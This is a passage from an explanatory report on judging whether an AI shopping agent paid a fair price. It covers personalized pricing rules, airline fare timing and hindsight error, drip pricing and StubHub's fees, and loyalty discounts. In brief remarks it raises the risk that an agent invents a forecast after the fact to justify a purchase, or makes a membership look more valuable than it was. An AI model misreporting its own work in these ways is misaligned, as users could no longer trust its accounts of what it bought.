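In Xie's model, proof only helps when it bears on the point in dispute. The seller could prove that its software applied the 20% rule, but that wouldn't settle whether the grinder is worth $150 or $140. Evidence about how the seller arrived at $150 might settle it, if it persuaded the buyer's agent to raise its estimate.

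Xie doesn't test this theory on real sales. Its basic version also gives the buyer no other shop to turn to, while a price check compares shops. The seller could come down to $112 and prove that it had followed its rule, but the user would still have overpaid by $7 if another shop had the grinder for $105. The model does provide a reason to save offers the agent refused. A seller that asks too much can lose later sales to the same buyer, but only if the buyer's agent remembers the offer and knows who made it.

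Google's Direct Offers feature, which it was piloting in January 2026, lets retailers make private discount offers to people shopping through its AI tools. Google told Swant that these are discounts, not different prices. The distinction matters little for a price check, because a shopper who gets $15 off a $120 grinder pays $105 and one who doesn't pays $120. Swant notes that Google did not explain what data it uses to decide when to show an offer. A user who later finds the grinder at $120 on the shop's own site might credit the agent with a clever purchase, even though many other people could have had the same offer.

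An agent could make such cases easier to judge by requesting the price twice just before it buys, once signed in and once from a fresh session without the user's details, and saving both prices. The store may still recognize that the second request comes from an agent, and a random price test could produce a difference unrelated to the user. But the user would have two prices from the time of purchase, which a check the next day can't provide.

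### What sellers have to disclose

The notice required by New York's disclosure law reads, "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." Groundwork Collaborative points out that the seller doesn't have to say which data it used, or whether the data raised or lowered the price. A purely random test uses no personal data, so if Instacart's account is right, the law does not seem to require a notice with the egg prices.

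The notice can also be hard to find. In January 2026 New York's attorney general wrote to Instacart asking about its pricing, and complained that shoppers could reach the company's disclosures only by clicking on fine print.

Since May 2022, the European Union's Consumer Rights Directive has required online sellers to tell consumers before they buy if automated decision-making has personalized the price. This requirement doesn't cover dynamic pricing or make sellers state what others would pay.

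The FTC's staff report of January 2025 covered only the firms that sell pricing tools. The agency now wants American sellers to disclose more than New York requires. On 19 August 2026 it published the *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026). Under the proposal, a seller that personalizes a price should say so clearly if people reasonably expect that price not to depend on their personal data. The seller should also disclose the basis for personalizing the price and the types of data involved. Omitting these disclosures would probably count as an unfair or deceptive practice under existing law. Merely calling a price "specially selected" would not be enough.

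The FTC's examples include a grocery chain that charges a customer more for milk because data show several children in the household, and a ride company that charges a user more because no rival's app is installed. The ride company's higher price applies to users who can't compare it with the rival's. A price check would easily miss it, because anyone who has the rival's app to make the comparison would be charged the lower price.

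The FTC says Congress has not given it the power to ban personalized pricing outright, and the statement would not be binding. The agency would still have to prove in each case that a seller had broken an existing law or rule.

Business groups and consumer advocates both objected to the proposal. Advertising groups told the agency that it "will create confusion and uncertainty", according to MediaPost's *FTC Personalized Pricing Disclosure Too Vague, Ad Industry Says* (2026). They have a point about vagueness, since a seller must guess what its customers reasonably expect. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, asked the FTC to withdraw the statement because it lacked evidence of a widespread problem, as MediaPost's *NetChoice To FTC* (2026) reports. The FTC concedes that little is known about how widely businesses personalize prices. That weakens the case for an economy-wide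 rule, but little is known partly because businesses keep the practice secret. Consumer advocates objected in a comment that disclosure does too little, according to Truth in Advertising's *With Personalized Pricing, Disclosure Is a Start, But Not a Finish Line* (2026).

The FTC's policy statement on personalized pricing is still a proposal. Its comment period ended on 25 September 2026, after an extension noted in DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026). On 28 October the FTC ordered nine companies, including Instacart, Target, Walmart and three airlines, to explain how they set prices. James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, reports that each has 45 days from receiving its order to reply, so the first answers are due around 12 December. The orders are part of a study and are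 not accusations of breaking the law.

None of these rules would give the user a benchmark price. A user who saw a notice beside the $120 grinder would not know whether the price without personal data was $105 or $135. The fuller disclosure the FTC wants would be more useful to an agent. For example, if a shop said it had used past purchases from the same account, the agent could sign out and request the price again. The FTC mentions private browsing as something an informed buyer might try.

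A shop could supply the missing comparison price by showing, next to the personalized price, what it would charge without personal data. That would be the counterfactual price only if the user could choose to pay it and no other shop would have sold the grinder for less.

### When a personalized price is lower

A price set without personal data can be higher than a personalized one. A shop that must charge everyone $120 loses customers who would have paid $110, and if it can recognize them, it may offer them a discount. The economists Dubé and Misra, whose field experiment Xie summarizes, estimated in 2023 that more than 60% of customers would pay less under personalized prices than under the seller's most profitable single price. The seller's profit would rise by 19%, but total consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they pay, would fall by 23%.

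Most buyers can pay less even when buyers as a group pay more, because the increases can be larger than the discounts. Suppose a shop sells the grinder to five people at $120 each, then switches to personalized prices, charging three of them $110 and the other two $150. If all five still buy, the three save a total of $30 and the other two pay a total of $60 more.

Competition should limit those increases, since a customer facing $150 can go elsewhere, but only if they or their agent check other sellers. The FTC reads the limited research to mean that personalized pricing probably raises profits, that some consumers gain while others lose, and that consumers are less likely to benefit as the methods become more sophisticated. In a survey by the researchers who ran the Instacart study, 72% of those who had used Instacart in the past year didn't want it to charge people different prices for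 any reason.

An agent that always shops anonymously would therefore cost some users money. If the shop offers the grinder to a student for $110 and to strangers for $120, an agent that hides the student's identity pays $10 too much. A check against the public price would miss the overpayment, because every anonymous visitor saw $120.

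## Airline and hotel bookings and the timing of a purchase

Instacart's five egg prices were all available at the same moment, but an airfare varies mostly over time, and a traveler who keeps looking after booking will often find a lower one. Checking the price an agent paid for a flight or hotel room therefore usually means judging whether it should have waited.

### How an airline decides which fares to sell

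A flight has a fixed number of seats, and a seat that is empty at takeoff earns nothing. Airlines therefore decide how many seats to sell at each price as departure approaches, a practice called revenue management. Hotels do the same with rooms, which earn nothing on nights they are empty.

Williams (2021), in *The Welfare Effects of Dynamic Pricing*, describes how U.S. airlines divide the work of pricing. One department files fares with conditions attached, grouped into lettered classes. Another decides how many seats to offer in each class. In an example from Alaska Airlines, the one-way economy fares were $174.60 and $189.60 in class L, $217.60 in class Q and $334 in class Y. The three cheaper fares had to be bought at least 14 days before the flight.

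The number of cheap seats an airline offers depends on its forecast of later demand. Suppose it can sell one more seat today for $200, or hold it for a business traveler who might pay $400 next week. If the airline estimates a 40% chance of that later sale, holding the seat is worth $160 on average, so it sells at $200. A burst of bookings might raise the estimate to 60%. Holding the seat is then worth $240, and the airline closes the $200 fare class. If a quiet week follows and the estimate drops below 50%, the airline reopens the class and the fare falls.

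Hotels sell each night separately, so one busy night can raise the price of a whole stay. Many also let guests cancel without charge until shortly before arrival. Late cancellations put rooms back on sale, and a hotel with many cancellations may cut its rates in the last few days.

### Fares on 12,119 flights

Williams recorded the cheapest economy fare on 12,119 flights daily for the last 60 days before departure, in the spring and summer of 2012 and 2019. The average one-way fare rose from about $200 to nearly $400 over that period, but not steadily, with an average of 10.4 fare changes per flight.

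Well before departure, fares rose about as often as they fell. They tended to rise after someone booked and to stay the same or fall when nobody did. Close to departure, they rose regardless of bookings, because late buyers are more often business travelers who will pay more. Some of the sharpest increases came when an advance-purchase deadline passed, although fares rose on fewer than 60% of flights at the seven-day deadline.

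Comparing the fare an agent paid with later fares is more likely to produce a false alarm when the agent booked early. Seven weeks before departure, the next fare change is about as likely to be a cut as a rise. An agent that books three days before departure will look better even if it searched carelessly, because few later fares will be lower.

Most of these routes had only one airline flying nonstop, usually Alaska. On the few competitive routes in the sample, the regular fare increases were smaller and cuts were more common, so false alarms are probably more frequent there.

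The price a traveler pays depends partly on when they book. Williams estimates that, compared with a single price for each flight, dynamic pricing helps leisure travelers who book early but leaves passengers as a whole 6.3% worse off, because business travelers who book late pay much more. An agent told on Monday to book a flight for Thursday will pay a late fare however well it searches.

### The hindsight error

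Suppose a fare is $300 today. Tomorrow it will be $340 with probability 0.7 or $250 with probability 0.3. The average cost of waiting is

0.7 × $340 + 0.3 × $250 = $313

so the agent should buy today. But 30% of the time the user will look tomorrow, see $250 and conclude that the agent wasted $50. Over 100 such purchases, the agent would save $40 on 70 tickets and lose $50 on 30. Its users would be $1,300 better off in total, and 30 of them would have a complaint.

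An agent that waited and paid $250 would look good under the same check, even though waiting costs an average of $13 more per ticket. In this example, waiting is the better choice only if the chance of a price cut exceeds 44%. If the chance were 40%, buying immediately would still be right, but it would fail the check 40% of the time.

Checking on many days makes the problem much worse. If each of the 20 days after a booking has an independent 10% chance of a lower fare, the chance of seeing at least one is

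1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

Almost any early booking would fail this check. The agent could have collected the saving only by knowing which day to wait for.

A low fare often lasts several days, so real fares are not independent from day to day. If every fare lasted four days, the 20 days would contain only five separate chances, and the figure would drop to 41%. A user can reduce the error further by choosing one comparison day in advance instead of looking until a lower fare turns up.

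### What the agent could have known

It is fairer to judge the choice by what the agent could have known at booking. The agent should buy if today's fare is no higher than the expected cost of waiting, including the risk that the flight sells out, as 15.7% of the flights in Williams's sample did. The user's circumstances matter too. Someone who could not afford a $340 fare might sensibly pay $300 today rather than risk having to pay $340 later, even if waiting would cost $295 on average.

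To apply this standard, the user needs a record, saved at the time of purchase, of the fares the agent saw and the forecast it used. Otherwise, the agent could invent a forecast afterwards to justify whatever it did.

An operator needs many bookings to judge whether the forecasts were any good. Suppose it collects 100 bookings like the $300 one, each with a forecast 30% chance of a fare cut the next day. If the forecasts were accurate, about 30 of the fares should have fallen. If 55 fell, the forecasts were much too low, and the agent should have waited to buy.

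This standard also catches mistakes that an ordinary price check misses. Suppose the four Alaska fares were the only ones on sale, and the cheapest class still open 15 days before departure was Q, at $217.60. An agent that waited two days would miss the 14-day deadline and pay $334. A user who checked the next morning would see $334 again and think the agent had done well, even though the fare rules had already shown that missing the deadline would cost an extra $116.40.

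### Fare forecasts from Hamlet to the present

In *To buy or not to buy* (2003), Oren Etzioni, Rattapoom Tuchinda, Craig Knoblock and Alexander Yates tested whether a program could learn when to buy an airline ticket. They recorded more than 12,000 fares over 41 days. Their software collected fares every three hours, according to USC Viterbi's *To buy, or not to buy?* (2003). They then trained a program called Hamlet to tell simulated passengers whether to buy or wait.

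The researchers compared Hamlet's advice with the best possible sequence of decisions, which only someone who knew the future fares could have followed. This comparison is a reasonable use of hindsight because it shows how much money passengers could have saved. Some passengers could have saved nothing because they started looking too close to departure.

The paper reports savings for 341 simulated passengers. A University of Washington press release gives the number as 607 for a 41-day pilot and says Hamlet approached "a 90 percent score in saving money". Because the totals differ, the two may describe different versions of the test. The 90 percent score is for saving money, not for the share of fare changes that the program predicted correctly.

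Hamlet's methods became a product in June 2006, when the website Farecast opened to the public. In *Farecast.com*, Etzioni (2006) wrote that extensive simulations had shown the site's predictions to be accurate, but that the company was not releasing the details. Google Flights and the travel app Hopper later offered travelers similar advice.

Hamlet's results and Farecast's unpublished simulations don't show how accurate any forecast is in 2026. A user should treat advice to wait as unproven unless the company behind it has published a test on recent fares.

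Even a published accuracy figure can be misleading. In the $300 example, a tool that always predicted a rise would be right 70% of the time without using any information about the flight. A better test would compare what travelers paid when they followed the advice with what they would have paid by always buying immediately.

Airlines are also changing the pricing patterns that forecasting tools have to learn. PYMNTS's *Airlines’ AI-Powered Pricing Could Mean Fewer Cheap Fares* summarizes a July 2026 Bloomberg report that airlines are relying less on fixed rules, such as raising fares once a flight is a quarter full. AI systems reprice seats faster and leave travelers fewer chances to find bargains, although an analyst quoted in the report expects fares to fall on quieter flights. A forecasting tool trained on fares set under the old rules could become less accurate without its users noticing.

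### When two bookings are not the same

A later fare is a valid benchmark only if it is for the same thing. Two tickets for seats in the same row can come with different rights to change or cancel, choose a seat or check a bag.

Delta Air Lines is adding to these differences. The company said on its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that it had finished introducing Basic, Classic and Extra versions of Delta Comfort, its extra-legroom section, and would extend them to all its premium cabins that quarter. *Delta rolls out cheaper first-class, business fares with fewer perks* (Compton, 2026) describes the new basic fares as a cheaper way into those cabins. A user whose agent bought a Classic first-class ticket might later see a Basic one for less and think first class had become cheaper.

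Williams found that the price difference between basic economy and regular economy grew as departure approached, and that basic economy fares became harder to find. An agent that booked regular economy late may have had no basic fare to choose.

The number of travelers can also affect the fare. According to View from the Wing's *Airlines Now Quietly Let AI Set Ticket Prices*, some airlines offer their lowest fares only on bookings for more than one passenger, because business travelers usually book alone. A user who checks a couple's booking by searching for one seat may then see a higher fare and give the agent too much credit. The user may give the agent too little credit when only one cheap seat is left, because the airline may quote both travelers the higher fare while a search for one passenger still shows the cheap seat.

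To compare hotel prices, the checker has to match the room type, number of guests, breakfast and cancellation deadline. Suppose a room costs $170 if the guest pays in advance with no refund, or $200 with free cancellation. The flexible rate costs less on average if the chance of cancelling is above 15%, since 0.85 × $200 = $170. It also lets the user cancel and rebook if the price falls. If an agent chose the flexible rate for a user with uncertain plans, a checker that ignored the cancellation terms could wrongly conclude that the agent wasted $30.

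Many hotel chains charge less to loyalty program members who sign in, which raises the same issue as Amazon's Prime prices. But if joining is free and quick, the member rate may be the right benchmark for a non-member too, provided the agent had permission to sign the user up.

### Delta, Fetcherr and individual fares

Delta uses pricing software from Fetcherr, an Israeli company that also works with Virgin Atlantic and WestJet. In July 2025 Delta's president, Glen Hauenstein, said the airline used the software on about 3% of its domestic network, up from 1% the previous November. Delta aimed to reach 20% by the end of 2025, according to PhocusWire.

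In November 2024, Hauenstein told investors that Delta would eventually have a price available on a given flight and at a given time "to you, the individual", as Fortune's *Delta moves toward eliminating set prices in favor of AI* (2025) reports. The remark started the controversy, and three senators wrote to ask whether Delta was using people's personal data to set their prices.

In its reply, Delta (2025) said it had never used individualized prices based on personal data, was not testing them and did not plan to use them. Fetcherr's software uses aggregated data to forecast demand and recommend price changes, which Delta's analysts oversee. Delta also said that it publicly files its fares several times a day and that anyone can compare them without signing in.

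Fetcherr had described its aims more broadly. Sen. Warner (2025) and other senators quoted the company on weighing "past purchase behaviors, and the real-time context of each booking inquiry". Rep. García (2025) quoted its chief executive as saying it used all the data it could get. Neither remark shows what data Delta gave Fetcherr, and Delta says it shares no personal information with the company.

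Delta has denied that it sets, or plans to set, prices based on personal data. Leff (2026), in *Delta Will Use AI To Cut Costs*, argues that Delta answered a question about its present practice and avoided the one about its plans, which is not quite fair because the denial covers both. But Leff also points out that an airline could estimate what a shopper is willing to pay from the route, time, device, sales channel and behavior of similar shoppers. Delta could use such estimates to generate a separate offer for each search and might still maintain that it had kept its word.

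If Delta's account is right, two people who run the same search at the same minute should see the same fare. A user could test this by asking a friend to search as the agent books, using the same website or app and the same dates, passengers and fare type. Matching fares would support Delta's account for that search. If the fares differ, the user has reason to look further, although one of the searches might have returned an out-of-date fare.

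The dispute continued through 2026 without producing evidence of individual fares. In June, the head of the trade group Airlines for America told Congress that the group would support a ban on surveillance pricing (Maharishi, *Airline Lobby Backs Ban on Surveillance Pricing*, 2026). The group insists that no airline uses surveillance pricing. The US Department of Transportation called the issue one of "critical importance" but did not confirm an investigation (National Consumers League, *NCL Urges DOT Investigate Airline Pricing*, 2026).

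Three airlines, Delta, United and JetBlue, received the FTC's October orders. The FTC asked which data and tools go into a price and whether those inputs vary by individual or customer group, according to Airways Magazine's *FTC Demands Pricing Data From Delta, United and JetBlue*. The answers could therefore cover the methods Leff describes as well as the narrower practice Delta denies. *FTC orders companies including Delta to turn over data on personalized pricing* (Wenk, 2026) reports that Delta responded by repeating its 2025 statement.

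Sachs (2026) reported on 7 December, in *New lawsuit filed against Delta Air Lines alleging use of AI*, that a class action accuses Delta of using AI to set individualized ticket prices. So far this is only an allegation.

Air travelers may also have less legal protection than grocery shoppers. Leff notes that the law behind the FTC's proposed disclosure policy excludes airlines, whose unfair or deceptive practices the Department of Transportation regulates. He also says that federal law overrides state rules on airfares. If so, a user can't infer from a missing New York pricing notice that an airfare wasn't personalized. Hotels have no such exemption, and the FTC's draft gives the example of a hotel that raises its rate for a traveler attending a funeral (Willkie, 2026).

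### Whether repeated searches raise fares

Many travelers believe that airlines notice repeated searches and raise the fare. A purchasing agent can search far more often than a person, so if the belief is true, an agent could drive up the price its user pays.

JetBlue seemed to confirm the belief in April 2026. A customer complained on X about a fare increase of $230, according to a headline cited by the National Consumers League (2026), and JetBlue's account suggested clearing "cache and cookies" or using a private browsing window. The company later deleted the post, called it incorrect and apologized, according to index.vn's *Lawmakers question JetBlue about surveillance pricing allegations*. In October it said again that browsing history does not affect individual fares (Durbin, 2026, *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal data*).

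The post is weak evidence because its writer may have been repeating common advice. The denial is also weak evidence because it comes from the company under suspicion.

A fare can rise between two searches for ordinary reasons, such as another traveler booking or an advance-purchase deadline passing. Fares in Williams's sample changed an average of 10.4 times in 60 days, or about once every six days, so an agent that searched daily for two weeks would usually see at least one change. A rise within minutes is harder to explain this way. Williams thought a customer on these routes was unlikely to see the fare change within a day because a fare class had sold out, since the average flight gained less than one booking a day. Busier routes would have more such changes.

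Searches could also affect fares without airlines tracking individuals. If an airline counted searches as a sign of demand, an agent that searched 200 times for one traveler might look like 200 interested people. The fare could then rise for everyone, so private browsing would not avoid the increase, and a friend searching at the same minute would see the same price.

Two proposed class actions hint that airlines may have such data. *Airlines Sued Over Shared Fare Data Through ATPCO* (Levine, 2026) reports that the suits accuse six airlines, including Delta, of pooling private fare and "shopping data" through a company they own. The suits allege that the airlines kept fares high together, which is a different claim from reacting to one agent's searches. Comparison sites have sent airlines huge numbers of automated searches for years, so a system that treated every search as a likely buyer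 would already have badly overestimated demand.

This evidence leaves open whether an agent's searches raise fares, but a controlled test could settle much of the question. A researcher would choose a large number of flights and have agents search repeatedly for a random half of them. The next day, the researcher would check every fare from both the account that did the searching and a fresh device. A higher fare only on the searching account would suggest personal tracking. If the heavily searched flights became more expensive on both, the airline would probably be counting searches as demand.

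The test would need many flights, because fares change so much anyway. In Williams's data, the daily fare change had a standard deviation of about $31. With 100 flights in each half, an average effect smaller than about $9 would be hard to tell from chance. With 1,000 in each half, that threshold would be about $3.

Until someone runs such a test, a user has little basis for claiming that an agent's searches raised the fare. If the agent saw $300 in the morning and paid $340 in the afternoon, it is more useful to ask why it didn't buy in the morning.

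## StubHub's late fees and the comparison of total cost

The first price a website shows is often lower than what the buyer pays, because the seller adds charges later in the purchase. Economists call this drip pricing. Alma Economics' *Estimating the Prevalence and Impact of Online Drip Pricing* (2023), a study for the British government, found such charges at 46% of 525 online sellers, not counting delivery fees. The researchers chose sectors where they expected late charges, so that figure doesn't describe online shopping in general. The rate was 72% among transport and communication sellers and 15% among retailers.

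Fees added at checkout make it easy to compare the wrong prices. On 14 May 2025 the ticket resale site StubHub listed a seat at a Dallas Cowboys football game for $236 and added a $59 fee at checkout, according to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026). The seat cost $295 before tax. An agent that found an equally good seat elsewhere for $280, including all fees, would have saved its user $15. But a user who remembered StubHub's $236 listing would conclude that the agent had wasted $44.

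### The StubHub experiment

StubHub had measured the effect of late fees ten years earlier. The site was then showing full prices from the start, but from 19 to 31 August 2015 it hid the fees from a random half of its visitors until checkout, where it added 15% of the ticket price plus any shipping. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2018) analyzes the results, which cover several million users.

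Sellers could not charge the two groups different prices, so any given seat cost the same in the end. Yet the late-fee group spent 20.64% more. Its members were 14.1% more likely to buy anything, and those who bought spent 5.42% more on average. Adding the two effects gives an increase of roughly 19.5%, and the share that came from larger purchases is

5.42 / (14.1 + 5.42) ≈ 28%

The researchers attribute this share to buyers choosing better seats, and the late-fee group did buy relatively more seats in the first few rows. The 28% is a minimum because late fees also drew in people who would not otherwise have bought a ticket, and they probably chose cheaper seats, which pulled down the group's average. The researchers calculate that the effect of better seats could even be larger than that of extra buyers.

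Many visitors changed their minds when they saw the total. The late-fee group was about 19% more likely to click on a ticket, but almost 45% less likely to complete the purchase after reaching the checkout. Fewer than a quarter went back to look for another seat. Experience helped only a little. Late fees still raised spending by 15% among people who had visited the site at least ten times before. One explanation is that even a buyer who expects a fee has to calculate it again for every ticket.

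These purchases would pass an ordinary price check, because nobody paid more than anyone else for the same seat. Buyers lost by choosing a better seat than they would have wanted at its full price, or by buying at all. A purchasing agent could make the same mistake. If it compares tickets by the prices shown before fees, it may decide that a front-row seat is worth an extra $40 when the difference, with a 15% fee, is $46. The receipt will match StubHub's price for that seat, so the agent will pass the check.

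### Gift cards and a shopping assistant

Overpayment is easier to see when the goods are identical. In a 2025 Boston University experiment, Benjamin Lu and three colleagues gave 1,608 people $15 each to buy real gift cards in an online marketplace. The researchers varied how much of the price appeared at the start and how much later. People paid more for the same cards when fees appeared late than when the full price appeared first. The average increase levelled off at about 10%, with a maximum of 13%.

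Some participants also had an automated assistant that pointed out when an identical card was available for less and linked to it. The assistant cut the number of overpayments by 63%, so more than a third still occurred despite the link to the cheaper card. A purchasing agent that bought the cheaper card itself might have prevented more of them.

The assistant also reduced overpayment enough that a seller would have earned more by showing the full price from the start. Participants who were shown fees late trusted the marketplace less, even though an outside seller had set the fees, and the assistant somewhat increased this distrust.

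Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, cite the experiment as evidence that such tools save their users money. But the comparison was easy for the assistant in the experiment, because the cards were identical and their full prices were available to it. A real agent has to find the full prices first.

### Whether an agent can find the full price

Prices revealed late can mislead AI agents too. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated shop whose search results showed the price of a product's basic version, while the price of the version the user had asked for appeared only on the product page. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, at a low reasoning setting, bought the best product every time when the search results showed full prices, but only 83.3% of the time when they didn't. GPT-5.6-Terra, a weaker model, made a poor purchase in 35 of 60 trials,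 and in all 35 it bought the product whose full price appeared late. OpenAI has since released newer models, which may do better.

In that test, the agent could have found the full price by opening one more page. Real shops may not publish it before checkout. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) assessed 330 online merchants with software that identified itself as automated and never opened a cart. The software could determine the full cost at only 18 of them. The other 312 do not necessarily hide their prices, because the software could not read enough pages to rank about two-thirds of the merchants. An agent that enters the user's address and continues to checkout will usually see the total.

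An agent comparing the total cost at ten shops would have to go to checkout at all ten. If it goes to checkout only at the shop with the lowest first price, it may miss a lower total at another shop. Any record the agent keeps of rejected offers should therefore include their checkout totals.

### Adding up the total cost

The total cost of a purchase is everything the buyer pays because of it, less any discounts:

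total cost = item price + mandatory fees + shipping + tax − coupons − cashback + any share of a membership fee

A receipt settles some of these terms but leaves others to the checker's judgement.

| Term | On the receipt? | What the checker may have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Item price | Yes | Whether both offers are for the same item and quantity |
| Mandatory fees | Usually | Whether the buyer could really have avoided a fee labelled optional |
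| Shipping | Usually | How to divide one charge among several items |
| Tax | Usually | Whether the other price already includes it |
| Coupons | Only those the agent used | Whether this buyer could have used another one |
| Cashback | Often not, because it arrives later | Whether the money will arrive |
| Membership | No | Whether this purchase caused any of the fee |

Under the formula, the offer with the lower list price can have the higher total cost. Suppose one shop sells a coffee grinder for $105, with a $6 handling fee and $8 shipping. Another sells the same grinder for $120 with free shipping, accepts a $12 coupon and offers $3 cashback. If tax adds 8% to everything the user pays the shop, the first offer costs $128.52. The second costs $116.64 at checkout and $113.64 after the cashback.

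An agent that chose the $120 grinder therefore saved its user $14.88, though comparing only item prices would make it appear to have wasted $15. If the cashback never arrives, the saving falls to $11.88. Many price charts leave out shipping, so a user who takes a benchmark price from one has to add shipping.

The benchmark price needs to include the same charges as the paid price. Users often compare the total on a card statement, which includes tax and shipping, with the item price on a product page, which may include neither. This mistake almost always makes the agent's purchase look like a worse deal than it was.

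### When a membership fee counts

Suppose one shop sells an item for $80 with free shipping for members, and another sells it for $74 plus $7.99 shipping, or $81.99 in total. For a member, the first offer is $1.99 cheaper. But the membership costs $139 a year, which adds $2.78 to each order if the member places 50 a year. The first offer then costs $82.78, 79 cents more than the second.

Both calculations are correct, but for different questions. If the user paid the fee in January and can't get it back, an order in June doesn't change it, so the agent should choose the $80 offer. A check that added $2.78 to that offer would count the choice as a mistake, even though it saved the user $1.99.

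The fee counts when the user is deciding whether to join or renew. The 50 orders would save $99.50 in shipping and item prices, less than the $139 fee, so a user who wanted the membership only for these orders would lose money by buying it. At an average saving of $1.99 per order, recovering the fee would take 70 orders. Savings vary by order, so adding up the expected savings is better than relying on an average. If the membership also includes something the user would otherwise pay for, such as video streaming, only part of the fee should be weighed against the shopping savings.

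If the agent signs the user up for a membership just for one order, the whole fee counts toward the cost of that order. The receipt for the item would show $80 and free shipping, and the agent would appear to have saved $1.99. If the user never ordered from that shop again, they would be $137.01 worse off. The membership charge appears separately on the card statement, so a check of the order alone would miss it.

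An agent can also make a membership look more valuable than it is. Once the user has paid for the membership, the agent rightly favors the member shop, and by December the account may show 50 free deliveries. Those deliveries would have cost $7.99 each, or $399.50 in total, but the other shop's items were $6 cheaper per order, so the user saved only $99.50. Before renewing, the user should check what the same orders would have cost elsewhere.

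### Splitting the price of a bundle

A shop sells product A for $70 and product B for $50, or both for $100. If an agent buys the bundle, what did A cost?

A's cost depends on what the user would have done about B. A user who was going to buy B anyway paid only $50 extra to get A as well. For a user who would otherwise have bought A alone, A cost $70 and adding B cost another $30. If B is worth $40 to the user, A effectively cost $60. A's cost can therefore be anywhere from $50 to $70. Dividing the $100 in proportion to the separate prices is only a bookkeeping rule, which gives A a cost of $58.33.

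The rule can produce a false alarm. Suppose another shop sells A for $55. A check that puts A's cost at $58.33 would report a $3.33 overpayment. But a user who wanted both products would have paid $105 by buying A from the other shop and B from the first one, so the bundle was $5 cheaper. The checker should compare the total cost of everything the user wanted instead of dividing the price.

That doesn't work if the user asked only for A. The bundle is $20 cheaper than buying A and B separately, but it costs $30 more than A alone, so it was a good purchase only if B is worth at least $30 to the user.

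Free-shipping thresholds raise the same issue. Adding a $6 item to avoid a $7.99 shipping charge saves $1.99 even if the user throws the item away. A check of the extra item alone would count it as $6 wasted.

### Supermarket loyalty prices

Many supermarkets charge loyalty program members less for some products. Membership is usually free, so there is no fee to spread over the orders, but as with Amazon's Prime prices, the right benchmark depends on whether the user is a member.

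The Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition and consumer regulator, studied loyalty pricing at five supermarkets. Its report, *Loyalty pricing in the groceries sector* (2024), found average member discounts of 17% to 25% on loyalty-priced products, depending on the supermarket. An agent that shops without the user's membership number could therefore miss a substantial discount.

Price records show that supermarkets mostly do not raise the non-member price to make the discount look bigger, although 55% of shoppers in the CMA's survey thought they did. For 92% of the approximately 50,000 products the CMA examined, the non-member price during the promotion was no higher than the price everyone had paid in the previous 28 days. Only 0.6% had a non-member price above the usual price both before and after the promotion, and other promotions might explain many of those cases.

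A genuine discount may still not be the best price available. The CMA compared 429 branded products on loyalty promotions with the same products at other supermarkets.

| Result for the loyalty price | Products | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 154 | 36% |
| Equal cheapest | 214 | 50% |
| More expensive than another supermarket's price | 61 | 14% |

An agent that always accepted the loyalty price would have missed a lower price for about one product in seven. The comparison left out the discount chains Aldi and Lidl, which do not sell online or stock enough of the same brands. It also compared products one at a time, and a shopper who saved 30 pence on one might have to pay for a second delivery.

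Small differences in pack size can also distort a comparison. The CMA found that some supermarkets sold the same brands in slightly different sizes. If an agent pays £3.00 for 500 grams and the user later finds a 450-gram pack for £2.80, the second pack costs less but is more expensive per gram. Comparing prices per gram or per item solves this problem, unless the user just wanted one pack.

The usual price is harder to determine. Of the 429 products, 80% were also on promotion at another supermarket, and loyalty promotions lasted 17 to 26 days on average. A user who checks a month after the purchase may find a higher price and give the agent too much credit.

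Some loyalty prices are also personal. Sainsbury's "Your Nectar Prices" give individual members up to 30% off products they often buy, according to the CMA, so one member's price is the wrong benchmark for another's. Tesco had a paid tier, Clubcard Plus, which cost £7.99 a month in October 2024 and gave members 10% off their groceries twice a month. A member had to spend at least £79.90 across those two trips to recover the fee. The discount applied only in stores, so an agent that ordered online could not have used it.

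### Rules on showing fees

The American rule on late fees took effect on 12 May 2025 and covers only live-event tickets and short-term lodging. A business that shows a price for either must show the total price more prominently than any other. The total must include every mandatory charge the business knows about and can calculate, but the FTC lets it leave out taxes, shipping and optional extras until just before payment. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues point out that a hotel can therefore obey the rule and still leave an agent unable to tell whether a room fits a fixed budget.

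Sellers can't always avoid the rule by calling a fee optional. *FTC Issues FAQs on Fees Rule*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, explains that FTC staff may treat a charge as mandatory if the business adds it automatically and removes it only when the customer asks. The rule applies only to tickets and rooms, so it doesn't cover the grinder's $6 handling fee.

StubHub publicly supported the rule, but the FTC accused it of planning to comply late. Its internal plan left football tickets until last because the National Football League was publishing its schedule that week, which would bring in many buyers. A company document from June 2025 gave the commercial reason: "Lowest lead-in price wins." The FTC alleges that StubHub had given up full upfront prices in August 2015 because rivals who hid their fees had an advantage. This is a good argument for a rule that binds every seller, since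 a single site that shows full prices looks more expensive even when its totals are the same.

StubHub agreed to pay $10 million, which will go to customers who bought tickets from 12 to 14 May 2025, according to the FTC. In the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), the company neither admits nor denies the allegations. Its spokesperson said some listings "may have displayed ticket prices exclusive of fees" during those three days, Fox Business' *StubHub reaches settlement to refund $10 million to customers over 'deceptive' pricing* reports.

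British law is broader. Leaving unavoidable costs out of a total price could already break consumer law in 2023, according to Alma Economics. It also estimated that late charges other than delivery fees led people to spend an extra £595 million to £3.5 billion online each year. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 now requires sellers in most trades to include unavoidable charges in the prices they advertise. The Act also lets the CMA decide for itself whether a business has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

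These rules make the first price shown a better benchmark for tickets and rooms. But they don't limit the total, so a seller that can no longer add a $59 fee at checkout may advertise the ticket for $295.

### Fees in a simulated rental market

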